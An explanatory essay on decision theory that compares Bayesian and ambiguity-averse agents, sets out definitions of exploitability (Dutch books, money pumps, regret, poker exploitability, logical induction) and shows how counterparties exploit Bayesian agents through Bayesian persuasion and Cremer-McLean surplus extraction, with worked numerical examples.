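# Whether Ambiguity-Averse Agents Are More or Less Exploitable than Bayesian Agents

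## The agents being compared: one probability or a set of probabilities

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it does not know how its choice will turn out. The standard account describes a Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to every possibility, revises those probabilities as it learns more, and picks the option with the best average result. A rival account starts from cases where the evidence seems too thin to support any single probability, a kind of uncertainty that economists call ambiguity. An agent is ambiguity-averse if it prefers known odds to unknown ones to a degree that no single probability could justify.

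The choice between the two accounts matters in practice when the agent deals with someone who gains from its response, such as a bookmaker, a seller or a contract drafter. This counterparty may know more than the agent, or may even have arranged the odds, and wants the agent's money or sometimes only its compliance. Whether the Bayesian or the ambiguity-averse agent loses more to it depends on exactly how each chooses.

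### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from a 1961 article by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion the agent doesn't know, so there could be anywhere from zero to sixty black balls. The agent can bet on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn.

| Bet that pays $100 on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| red | exactly 1/3 |
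| black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| black or yellow | exactly 2/3 |

In a handbook survey of the field, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, report the usual pattern. People who can have either of the first two bets tend to take red, and people who can have either of the last two tend to take black or yellow. Each choice looks sensible enough, but no single probability fits both:

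- Taking red over black means that red is more likely than black.
- Taking "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" means that black is more likely than red, since yellow wins either way.

Risk aversion does not explain these choices. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100, even though it knows the coin's odds. Every bet on the urn pays $100 or nothing, so an agent with one probability prefers whichever bet has the better chance of paying, however much it dislikes risk. It therefore cannot make both of the usual choices.

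### Three rules for choosing

Some notation helps. Call each colour that might come up a state, s. Call a bet, or any other option, an act, f, which gives the outcome f(s) in state s. A function u measures how much the agent values each outcome, and risk aversion is a matter of the shape of u. The Bayesian agent holds one probability distribution p and chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

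EU(f) = Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s))

Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising this quantity, for some p and some u. In the urn example, let $100 have utility 1 and nothing have utility 0, and let q be the probability the agent assigns to black. The four bets are worth 1/3, q, 1 − q and 2/3, in the order of the table. If q is 1/3, as the symmetry between black and yellow suggests, the agent is indifferent within each pair. If q is lower, it takes red and "red or yellow"; if q is higher, it takes black and "black or yellow". No value of q makes it strictly prefer the bet with known odds in both pairs.

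In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a foundation for a rule that does allow this. In place of one distribution the agent has a set of them, P, known as its set of priors (a prior is a distribution that the agent holds before any news arrives). It values each act by its lowest expected utility over the set, and then takes the act with the highest such value:

V(f) = min over p in P of Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s))

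This is the maxmin rule. Suppose P contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. Red is then worth 1/3 and "black or yellow" is worth 2/3, as before, because every prior in P gives them these probabilities. Black is worth 0, since there may be no black balls, and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3, since there may be no yellow ones. So the agent takes red in one pair and "black or yellow" in the other, as most people do. The worst case differs between the two bets the agent turns down, since it values black as if none of the sixty balls were black, and "red or yellow" as if all of them were.

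A narrower set can lead to the same choices. If an agent is sure the urn has at least 20 black balls and at least 20 yellow ones, its probability for black runs from 2/9 to 4/9. It therefore values a bet on black at 2/9 and a bet on "red or yellow" at 5/9. If the set shrinks to a single distribution, the rule becomes expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from several conditions, of which the most important here is the one they call uncertainty aversion. It requires an agent that is indifferent between two acts to like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. In the urn example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 to the maxmin agent with the widest set. But if a fair coin decides which of the two bets it holds, the agent wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains. The agent would therefore give something up to get this hedge. A Bayesian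 agent that is indifferent between the two bets would place no extra value on the mixture.

Savage also described a different cautious rule, in 1951, built on regret. An agent's regret for an act f in state s is the gap between the best it could have done in that state, using any act g on the menu M, and what it actually got:

reg(f, s) = max over g in M of u(g(s)) − u(f(s))

Under the minimax-regret rule, an agent chooses the act whose largest regret across all states is smallest. Bonanno (2021) illustrates the rule with three acts and three states in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*. The payoffs below are Bonanno's, in dollars, with the regret in brackets and utility equal to money.

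| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 (0) | 10 (20) | 2 (5) | 2 | 20 |
| Act 2 | 1 (9) | 30 (0) | 1 (6) | 1 | 9 |
| Act 3 | 4 (6) | 18 (12) | 7 (0) | 4 | 12 |

A maxmin agent guards against a low payoff, so if it rules out no distribution, it takes act 3, which guarantees $4. A minimax-regret agent guards against missing out on a higher payoff. It takes act 2, even though that act has the lowest guaranteed payoff of the three, because it could miss out on more with either of the others.

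*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes a version of the regret rule for sets of priors, in which an agent calculates the expected regret of an act under each prior and judges the act by the highest figure. With a single prior, this ranks acts exactly as expected utility does, and with every possible prior it reduces to Savage's rule. In the urn example, an agent with the widest set of priors chooses black when offered only red and black, because its expected regret could be as high as 2/3 for red (if all sixty balls are black) but is at most 1/3 for black. A minimax-regret agent therefore need not show Ellsberg's pattern, and its choice can depend on which other options are available.

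Economists have also developed milder forms of ambiguity aversion than maxmin. In the smooth model, the agent assigns probabilities to the priors and averages over them, giving extra weight to those under which the act does badly. In the variational model, the agent considers every distribution but adds a penalty to the less plausible ones, so a far-fetched worst case has little influence on its choice.

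### What news does to a set of priors

A Bayesian agent responds to evidence using Bayes' rule, under which the probability of an event given some news is the probability of the event and the news together, divided by the probability of the news. If the agent gives each colour a probability of 1/3 and then learns that the ball is not yellow, its probability for red becomes 1/3 ÷ 2/3, or 1/2.

An agent with a set of priors can update each prior separately by Bayes' rule, which is called prior-by-prior updating. Suppose the agent learns that the ball is red or black. If a prior gives black probability b, its new probability for red is 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + b). This is 1 when b is 0 and 1/3 when b is 2/3. Before the news, the agent knew that the chance of red was 1/3. Afterward, it could be anything from 1/3 to 1, even though the news was true and relevant.

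Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, do this calculation on an urn with 120 balls and regard its consequences as grounds for doubting the whole approach. Before the draw, the maxmin agent preferred "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Once it learns that the ball is not yellow, it prefers red, worth 1/3 at worst, to black, worth 0 at worst. It abandons its plan even though the plan allowed for this outcome. The agent therefore lacks dynamic consistency, and a bookmaker can build a sequence of bets that exploits the reversal.

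The agent could instead keep only the priors that made the news most likely, a method that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in a later paper. Here that leaves the prior with no yellow balls, on which black has a probability of 2/3, so the agent sticks with "black or yellow". But it drops another preference it had before the draw, for plain red over plain black. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that every updating rule produces this kind of inconsistency in some example.

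Prior-by-prior updating can also hinder learning. In an example from Halpern and Leung, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down a flight of stairs. It has two priors, one under which exactly one cupcake broke and one under which exactly ten did. A passer-by tells the robot, truthfully, that the first 100 cupcakes are fine. A Bayesian robot that had started at even odds would now be about 72 per cent confident that only one broke. The robot with two priors learns nothing about which is right, because each prior still assigns probability 1 to its own number. Ten broken cupcakes would remain its worst case even if the first 990 were fine. Halpern and Leung suggest giving each prior a weight that rises or falls with how well it predicted the observations, which works if the process behind them stays the same over time. That condition may not hold when a counterparty adapts to the agent.

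### Agents that decline to rank

Ambiguity aversion is easy to confuse with incomplete preferences. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that an agent with a set of priors should prefer one act to another only when it has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. In the urn example, red is better under some priors and black under others, so this agent does not rank them. Bewley added that it then keeps whatever it already has. An ambiguity-averse agent, by contrast, prefers red and would pay for it.

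Bewley's agent and a maxmin agent can share the same beliefs. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* derives both agents' rankings from one set of priors. Bewley's unanimous ranking covers the choices that the agent can defend against any objection, and the maxmin ranking covers the choices that it has to make anyway. In a negotiation, Bewley's agent turns down any swap that is worse under even one of its priors, whereas a maxmin agent that has to pick between two unfamiliar options can always do so, and the counterparty may be able to predict its choice.

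### How people choose

Real people do not closely match any of these agents. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 subjects each divided a budget among three assets 50 times, at changing prices. Each asset paid out in one of three states. As with the urn, the subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the other two shared the rest. For comparison, another 168 subjects took part in an otherwise identical experiment in which they knew that all three states were equally likely.

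Dembo and colleagues scored how well each theory fitted each subject's choices, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 means roughly that the subject wasted up to a tenth of the budget through choices inconsistent with the theory. No subject facing unknown odds fitted expected utility perfectly, and 28.6 per cent scored above 0.9. Scores were similar when the odds were known, so ambiguity did not make people noticeably worse at maximising expected utility.

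Dembo and colleagues tested a model of choices in which two uncertain payoffs have a combined probability of 2/3, but the split between them is unknown. The model's parameter α is the share of that 2/3 that the subject in effect puts on the lower payoff. A subject with α = 1/2 is a Bayesian agent with equal probabilities, and one with α = 1 is a maxmin agent with the widest set of priors. The best-fitting values clustered just above 1/2, which suggests mild ambiguity aversion on average, but individuals varied a lot. This model did better for 42.9 per cent of subjects, while 44.8 per cent were closer to a model with a single probability and no requirement to maximise expected utility.

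A maxmin agent with a narrower set of priors can make the same choices as an agent with a low α, though, so a low α is not quite evidence against maxmin. For instance, a maxmin agent that gives each unknown state a probability between 1/6 and 1/2 would choose as if α were 3/4. The data do count against the idea that people typically plan for the most extreme urn imaginable.

### Three positions on exploitation

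In Ellsberg's story nobody stands to gain from the contents of the urn. When the person selling the bets also filled the urn, people disagree about whether ambiguity aversion protects the agent. Some hold that a maxmin agent is protected because it accepts only deals that look good enough under every distribution it takes seriously. Others hold that its caution gives a counterparty new ways to profit, by exploiting the agent's reversals and its willingness to pay to escape ambiguity. A third position, in line with an argument that Al-Najjar and Weinstein make about rigged odds, is that a Bayesian agent will turn down the bad bets if it suspects its counterparty, so it does not need ambiguity aversion.

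## What it means for an agent to be exploitable

People who disagree about whether caution protects an agent often mean different things by "exploit". A bookmaker who profits from a bettor whatever happens has clearly exploited the bettor. A dealer who sells a faulty car to a buyer who couldn't have known about the fault has also exploited the buyer in a looser sense, even if the buyer reasoned well. Philosophers, economists, poker researchers and computer scientists define the word differently, and their definitions can rank the same two agents in opposite orders by how exploitable they are.

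A seller asks $55 for an item that cost the seller $30 and may be worth $40 or $100 to the agent. (Utility equals money here.) A Bayesian agent that gives the higher figure a probability of 1/3 values the item at 2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 100 = $60, so it buys. A maxmin agent whose priors put that probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3 values the item at $40, so it refuses. The Bayesian agent loses $15 if the item is worth $40, while the maxmin agent misses a gain of $45 if it is worth $100.

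### Losses that need no inside knowledge

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the oldest test, the Dutch book, to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. In the standard set-up, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes, an agent names a betting quotient q for a claim and is willing to take either side of a bet at that rate. The buyer of a bet with stake S pays qS and receives S if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets X₁, …, Xₙ, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money in every state:

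X₁(s) + … + Xₙ(s) < 0 for every state s

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent with a degree of belief of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. The agent will pay $1.02 for two bets that together return $1.

Kemeny and Lehman each proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for an agent whose betting quotients obey the laws of probability, so a Bayesian agent cannot be exploited this way. Neither can a maxmin agent, as long as no new information arrives between the bets. It accepts a bet only if the expected value is at least zero under every one of its priors, and such bets cannot add up to a loss in every state.

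The bookmaker needs to know only the agent's odds. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, stipulates that the bookmaker has no information about the world that the agent lacks. For Armendt, the sure loss is a vivid way to expose a flaw in the agent's beliefs, namely that it gives the same option two different values, so it does not matter whether such a bookmaker exists. The bookmaker's existence matters more to someone worried about losing money. The agent can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and it would make a sure gain if a bookmaker took the opposite side of every bet.

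A money pump relies on a series of choices. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a professor who prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The professor starts with A, pays a dean $20 to swap it for C, pays $20 to swap C for B, and pays another $20 to get A back. The result is the original contract and $60 less. More generally, an agent fails the test if it ends up with an act f when an act g was available throughout and was better in every state:

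u(f(s)) < u(g(s)) for every state s

Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance and that the exploiter use no knowledge the agent lacks, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. An agent that looked ahead would stop after the dean's first swap, but Gustafsson constructs other series of offers that exploit even this agent. Unlike the professor's preferences, a maxmin agent's preferences are not cyclic, but they can change when the agent gets new information, as in the urn example, and this can lead to the same kind of loss.

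An agent can also turn down money that was certain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets, offered one straight after the other, on something like whether it will rain tomorrow:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

An agent is offered two bets. Bet A wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. A Bayesian agent always takes at least one bet, because A is attractive if the agent's probability of rain is below 60 per cent and B is attractive if it is above 40 per cent. A maxmin agent whose probabilities of rain range from 10 to 80 per cent values A at −$5 and B at −$7.50 if it judges each bet alone. It therefore refuses both, and forgoes the sure $5 it would get by taking them together.

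Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent must have a single probability distribution. Chandler disputes this in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Bradley and Steele (2014) also dispute it in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, arguing that an agent with a set of distributions can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. An agent using the maxmin rule takes both bets and collects the $5 if it knows that B is coming and treats the two as a package. When it does refuse, the counterparty only keeps $5 it was offering to give away, which is closer to waste than to exploitation in the usual sense.

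### Agents with limited time to think

De Finetti's test is hard for an agent that cannot work everything out to pass. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 10 per cent to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Arithmetic determines the digit, so a bookmaker who has computed it can offer the agent a bet that the bookmaker is certain to win. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that an agent would have to know every logical truth to be safe from such bets.

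"Logical Induction" proposes a weaker standard for agents with limited computing power. Each day the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical claim and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A trader's possible gains and losses on a given day are calculated from every way the claims could turn out that is consistent with what mathematicians have proved by then. The trader exploits the agent if, over all days, its possible gains have no upper limit but its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount.

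An agent meets what Garrabrant and colleagues call the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days. An agent that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail, because a trader could buy one share a day and, once the statement was proved, make 50 cents on each new share.

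Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion, though they call the algorithm impractical. The criterion protects an agent only in the long run. The agent can lose any finite amount before its prices improve, so a single bad purchase never counts as exploitation. The criterion also assumes that the agent must trade at its own prices, so it does not directly cover an agent that declines a bet because it does not know the odds.

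### Losing to someone who knows more

Most people who lose money to others lose it for reasons other than inconsistent preferences. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility, because otherwise others could lead them into guaranteed losses. Bales objects that the argument relies on a narrow idea of exploitation. Fraudsters use false information, investors use a better understanding of the market, and states use the threat of force. All of these could work against an AI system with perfectly consistent preferences.

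Some successful organisations fail the consistency tests. A company board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if no member has cyclic preferences. Bales thinks this suggests, but does not prove, that such failures do little harm in practice.

A measure that does count losses to better-informed counterparties is the expected loss compared with walking away. If p* is the true distribution, the expected loss from an act f is

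L(f) = EU(walk away) − EU(f), with both terms calculated under p*

When the item is worth $40, the agent loses $15 by buying it for $55. Because L is an average, a loss on one unlucky purchase does not by itself count as exploitation. Suppose the seller has a large stock, a third of it worth $100 apiece and the rest $40, and picks items to offer at random. The agent loses money on two purchases out of three but gains $5 on average, so on this definition the seller is not exploiting it. If the seller offers only the $40 items, the agent loses $15 each time. So p* has to describe the items the counterparty offers, which may be worse on average than its whole stock.

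### Distance from a guaranteed result

Poker researchers use "exploitability" as a technical term. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and each player has a strategy that secures at least a certain average payoff against any opponent. The highest average payoff that a player can secure in this way is the value of the game, v*. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure how far a strategy π falls short of this value against the opponent that does best against it:

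δ(π) = v* − min over opposing strategies σ of v(π, σ)

This opponent knows the agent's full strategy but cannot see its cards. A maxmin agent scores zero if it can randomise and rules out no opposing strategy, because it chooses the strategy with the highest guaranteed expected payoff.

A player with a score of zero can still lose money. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) gives the value of Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, as −1/18 of a chip per hand for the player who acts first. A player that always folds also loses money, because poker has compulsory bets. Timbers and colleagues give figures for a version of two-player Texas Hold'em with only a few permitted bet sizes. Over two hands, one in each seat, the best opponent wins 1.5 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) from a player that always folds, 2.33 from one that always calls, and 8.80 from one that acts at random.

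The formula measures only an agent's loss to its most damaging opponent, so a strong chess program that loses to one line of play is as exploitable, by this measure, as a program that always resigns.

Exploitability also leaves out what a player could have won from weak opponents. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, measured this in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards, by comparing a player using a near-unexploitable strategy with a system trained to adapt to its opponent. Against a wildly aggressive opponent, the near-unexploitable player won 0.018 big blinds per hand and the adaptive system won 0.839. But the adaptive system gave up some safety to win more, and it lost 0.165 big blinds per hand against an opponent that called slightly too often, while the near-unexploitable player roughly broke even.

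### Missed gains and the counterparty's profit

Regret counts missed gains as well as losses. For a single choice, it is the difference between the best available result and the actual one, as in Savage's rule. Buying an item for $55 when it is worth $40 gives a regret of $15, and refusing it at that price when it is worth $100 gives a regret of $45.

In repeated play, computer scientists usually compare the agent with the best single action in hindsight. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, use a general formula that includes this case. If the agent plays aₜ in round t and the counterparty plays bₜ, the agent's regret after T rounds is

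Reg(T) = max over actions a of Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

Suppose the seller makes 90 offers at $55, where 30 of the items are worth $100 and the other 60 are worth $40. An agent that bought every time would gain 30 × $45 − 60 × $15 = $450, so an agent that always refuses has a regret of $450. If all 90 items are worth $40, the agent that always refuses has no regret, and one that always buys has a regret of 90 × $15 = $1,350.

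An algorithm is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play goes on. This offers less protection than it seems to, because regret is calculated with the counterparty's moves held fixed, and a counterparty would often have acted differently if the agent had. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites a result that an auctioneer can take a bidder's entire gain from trade if the bidder uses one of several popular no-regret algorithms.

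It is also possible to start from the other side of the deal and measure how much the counterparty earns beyond some benchmark:

excess surplus = counterparty's payoff − benchmark payoff

The size of the excess depends heavily on the benchmark. The seller makes $55 − $30 = $25 on the item, so the excess is $25 if the benchmark is no sale. If the benchmark is a sale at the item's true worth of $40, the seller would have made $10 anyway, so the excess is $15. For repeated games, Brown and colleagues use the Stackelberg value, which is what a player can earn by committing to a strategy first and having the other player best-respond to it. A counterparty can get at least that much from any no-regret learner, so only earnings above it show that the counterparty has found something extra to exploit.

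### Scoring the purchase and the refusal

The table applies every definition to the Bayesian agent's purchase of an item worth $40 and the maxmin agent's refusal of an item worth $100.

| Definition | Purchase, worth $40 | Refusal, worth $100 | What the counterparty knows | Counts missed gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch book | none | none | the agent's odds | no |
| Money pump | none | none | the agent's preferences | no |
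| Sure gain refused | none | none | the agent's preferences | only certain ones |
| Exploitation by an efficient trader | none | none | the agent's prices, plus whatever an efficient program can work out | no |
| Expected loss against walking away | $15 | $0 | usually more about the item than the agent does | no |
| Distance from the guaranteed value | $15 | $0 | the agent's strategy | no |
| Regret | $15 | $45 | no assumption | yes |
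| Surplus beyond no sale | $25 | $0 | no assumption | no |

The purchase is not a Dutch book or a money pump because the item might have been worth $100, in which case buying would have been the better choice. Similarly, the maxmin agent did not refuse a sure gain, because the item might have been worth only $40. Measuring the distance from the guaranteed value extends the poker measure to this sale, which is not a zero-sum game. The agent can guarantee itself $0 by refusing, and it could lose $15 by buying.

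The maxmin agent is at least as safe as the Bayesian agent on every row except regret, where its score is three times as bad. But an agent that refused every offer would get the same scores. Most of these definitions count refusing an offer as harmless, so they favour caution. Across the 90 offers, if 30 of the items are worth $100, the Bayesian agent ends up $450 ahead of the maxmin agent. The seller also makes $25 on every sale, including those where the buyer gains $45, so a large surplus for the counterparty does not show that the agent lost anything.

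### What a principal would care about

Suppose a firm, the principal, has an AI agent buy spare parts on its behalf. The firm can test whether the agent is vulnerable to Dutch books and money pumps before deploying it, because the test requires only the agent's prices and choices, not the true worth of any part. Such a vulnerability could be costly in software, since anyone who found it could repeat the same trades until the budget ran out. Bales notes, however, that it does harm only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the trades.

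If the agent refuses sure gains, it is probably judging offers one at a time, and the firm could have it judge them together. The logical induction criterion would give some reassurance to a firm that could absorb heavy early losses, but it would not protect a fixed budget.

Expected loss is closest to what appears in the firm's accounts, although the firm may find out what a part was worth only after paying for it. The poker measure is how badly the agent could do against the supplier best placed to beat it. It matters if suppliers can work out the agent's strategy, perhaps by experimenting with a copy of the same model.

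A firm whose machines sit idle without parts would care about regret, because an agent that refuses too often could cost it more than one that sometimes overpays. Measuring the supplier's surplus is most useful to a firm that expects to deal with the same supplier again. If a part is worth $60 to the firm and cost the supplier $30, a price of $55 gains the firm $5 and the supplier $25, so the firm could ask for a much lower price next time.

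## How counterparties exploit Bayesian agents

A supplier that knows what a Bayesian agent believes and wants can predict how it will respond to any offer or piece of news. The supplier cannot trap such an agent in a Dutch book, but it can arrange the agent's information, or the terms of the deal, so that the agent's best response is also the one that pays the supplier most. If the agent's prior is also wrong, the agent can lose heavily on deals that look fair to it.

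### A prosecutor who knows the judge's prior

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant. The judge gets a utility of 1 from a just verdict and 0 from an unjust one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. Both initially give guilt a probability of 0.3. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and by law must report the full outcome. The judge knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

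Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor does best with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. When the judge sees a report of guilt, Bayes' rule gives

P(guilty | report of guilt) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

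This is just enough for a conviction, since Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | 30 guilty | 70 innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 30 | 30 |
| Acquitted | 0 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60 people even though she knows that only 30 are guilty. She is right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. The prosecutor therefore gains 60 convictions without making the judge worse off, but she gets none of the benefit of a full investigation, which would have made her right every time.

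No investigation could give the prosecutor more than a 60 per cent chance of conviction. A Bayesian agent's beliefs after seeing the result must average to its prior (here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Since each conviction requires a belief in guilt of at least 0.5, the chance of conviction cannot exceed 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

A seller can use the same method. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a firm that sells at a fixed price and chooses what kind of free trial to offer. In the earlier example, an item is worth $100 with probability 1/3 and $40 otherwise, so the agent values it at $60 and would refuse to pay $70. Suppose the seller publishes a test that every $100 item passes and half of the $40 items pass. Items that pass are worth $70 on average, so the agent buys them. The seller sells two-thirds of its stock at $70, and the agent gains nothing on average.

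The prosecutor needs to know the judge's prior quite precisely. If the prior is 0.25 instead of 0.3, the same report of guilt raises her belief only to 0.44, and she convicts nobody. The prosecutor also needs to know how much the judge minds each kind of mistake. Robertson finds that a prosecutor can still gain from persuading a judge who is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate that aversion.

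The result also depends on the prosecutor being unable to hide or distort the findings. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) uses the same example to show that a prosecutor who could say anything would get no convictions, because the judge would ignore the reports. A rule that forces the prosecutor to report the results honestly therefore makes it possible to persuade the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow think the assumption is realistic in some settings, such as clinical trials that researchers must register before enrolling patients.

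### Side bets that take the whole surplus

A seller usually has to leave buyers some of the gains from trade because it doesn't know how much they are willing to pay. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed that when bidders have information about each other, the seller can in many cases earn as much on average as if it knew what each bidder would pay.

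*Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) gives a small example. Two bidders each value an object at either $10 or $100, and the object is worth nothing to the seller. Both values are high with probability 1/3, both are low with probability 1/3, and they differ with probability 1/3. Each bidder therefore believes the other's value is low with probability 2/3 if their own value is low, and with probability 1/3 if their own value is high.

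The seller asks both bidders for their values and sells the object to the one who reports more, at the reported value, choosing at random if there is a tie. Anyone who reports a low value must also accept a side bet, which costs $30 if the other bidder reports a high value and pays $15 if the other reports a low one. The bet is worth different amounts to the two kinds of bidder:

- For a bidder whose value really is low, it is worth 2/3 × 15 − 1/3 × 30 = $0.
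- For a bidder whose value is high, it is worth 1/3 × 15 − 2/3 × 30 = −$15.

A high-value bidder might report a low value in the hope of getting the object for $10. This works only if the other bidder also reports a low value, which has a probability of 1/3, and the liar then wins the coin toss. The expected gain is 1/3 × 1/2 × $90 = $15, which the side bet cancels. Neither kind of bidder does better by lying, and both have an expected gain of zero. The seller earns $70 on average, which is the average value of the object to whichever bidder values it more. An ordinary second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the other's bid, would earn the seller $40 on average and leave the bidders a combined $30.

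In this particular example, a flat price of $100 would already earn $66.67, so the side bets add little to what a tough seller could get anyway. Their importance lies in how generally they work. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, describe an agent that stands to gain v(t) from some deal, where t is its type, meaning its private information. The seller offers a menu of entry fees, one for each type, and the fee c(s) varies with some state s that everyone observes later. If pₜ(s) is the probability that type t gives to state s, the seller extracts everything when

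Σₛ pₜ(s) · cₜ(s) = v(t), and Σₛ pₜ(s) · cᵣ(s) ≥ v(t) for every other type r

On average, each type's fee therefore equals what it stands to gain, and no other fee on the menu is cheaper for it. Such a menu exists if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. If the bidders' values were independent, every type would have the same beliefs, and the seller could not use side bets to distinguish them.

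### Why sellers rarely use such auctions

Cremer and McLean doubted that their own result described real auctions, and later economists found that it depends on many conditions. One is that bidders must be willing to risk paying without getting the item. A low-value bidder in Myerson's auction loses $30 whenever the other bidder's value is high. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is impossible in general if no bidder can be left worse off after the auction. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof that full extraction also fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability.

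Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction*, recall that even an arbitrarily small correlation between bidders' values can be enough for full extraction. But the payments grow without limit as the correlation shrinks, as Arya et al. (2009) point out in *Quasi-Robust Multiagent Contracts*. Suppose that in Myerson's example each bidder thought there was a 51 per cent chance that the other's value matched its own, instead of 67 per cent. To keep a high-value bidder honest, the side bet would have to cost about $562 if the other's value was high and pay about $540 if it was low. Few people would accept that bet for a chance at an object worth $10 to them.

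The seller must also know the bidders' beliefs. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) lists this among the assumptions that critics find unrealistic, along with the assumption that the bidders know the distribution exactly. Laohakunakorn adds that the bidders must be unable to learn more about each other. If a bidder could find out the other's value, it would know the outcome of the side bet in advance.

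Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, identifies the less obvious assumption that a bidder's beliefs reveal how much it would pay. If a bidder with a value of $60 and one with a value of $100 have the same beliefs about everyone else, they value every side bet equally, so the seller cannot use side bets to tell them apart. In simulations by Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, in *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design*, the seller's best possible revenue fell quickly as more values shared the same beliefs, down to what it could earn from a minimum price alone.

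Economists disagree about how common the cases are in which a seller can extract the full surplus. In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (2006), Heifetz and Neeman argue that the answer depends on which family of priors one considers. Lopomo and colleagues report that it also depends on the mathematical definition of "typical". They also study a model in which each type has a set of possible beliefs, and find that full extraction remains possible if the sets are small but fails if they are large enough. This holds whether the imprecision is in the seller's knowledge or in the bidders' own beliefs.

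Bidders can also counter the seller by coordinating. If both bidders always report low values in Myerson's auction, the seller gives away the object and $20. Myerson notes that the seller can avoid this by changing the payments.

Real people may do worse in Crémer–McLean auctions than a Bayesian agent would. In *An Experimental Study of Crémer–McLean Auctions*, Nishimura (2022) had 150 people, almost all undergraduates, bid in pairs over 40 rounds in two versions of the auction. They tended to bid more than the object was worth to them, so the seller earned 24 per cent more than the theory predicted in one version and 83 per cent more in the other. Bidders lost money on average, though they might have left if the rules had let them.

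### The same judge with the wrong prior

In the examples so far, a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs does no worse than if it had walked away, but an agent with a wrong prior can do worse. Suppose the judge still believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, but the true figure is 10 per cent. She responds to the reports as before, because her responses depend only on her beliefs. The prosecutor would choose the same investigation even knowing the true figure.

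| | 30% guilty, as she believes | 10% guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants she convicts | 60% | 48.6% |
| Share of them who are guilty | 50% | 20.6% |
| Verdicts she gets right | 70% | 61.4% |
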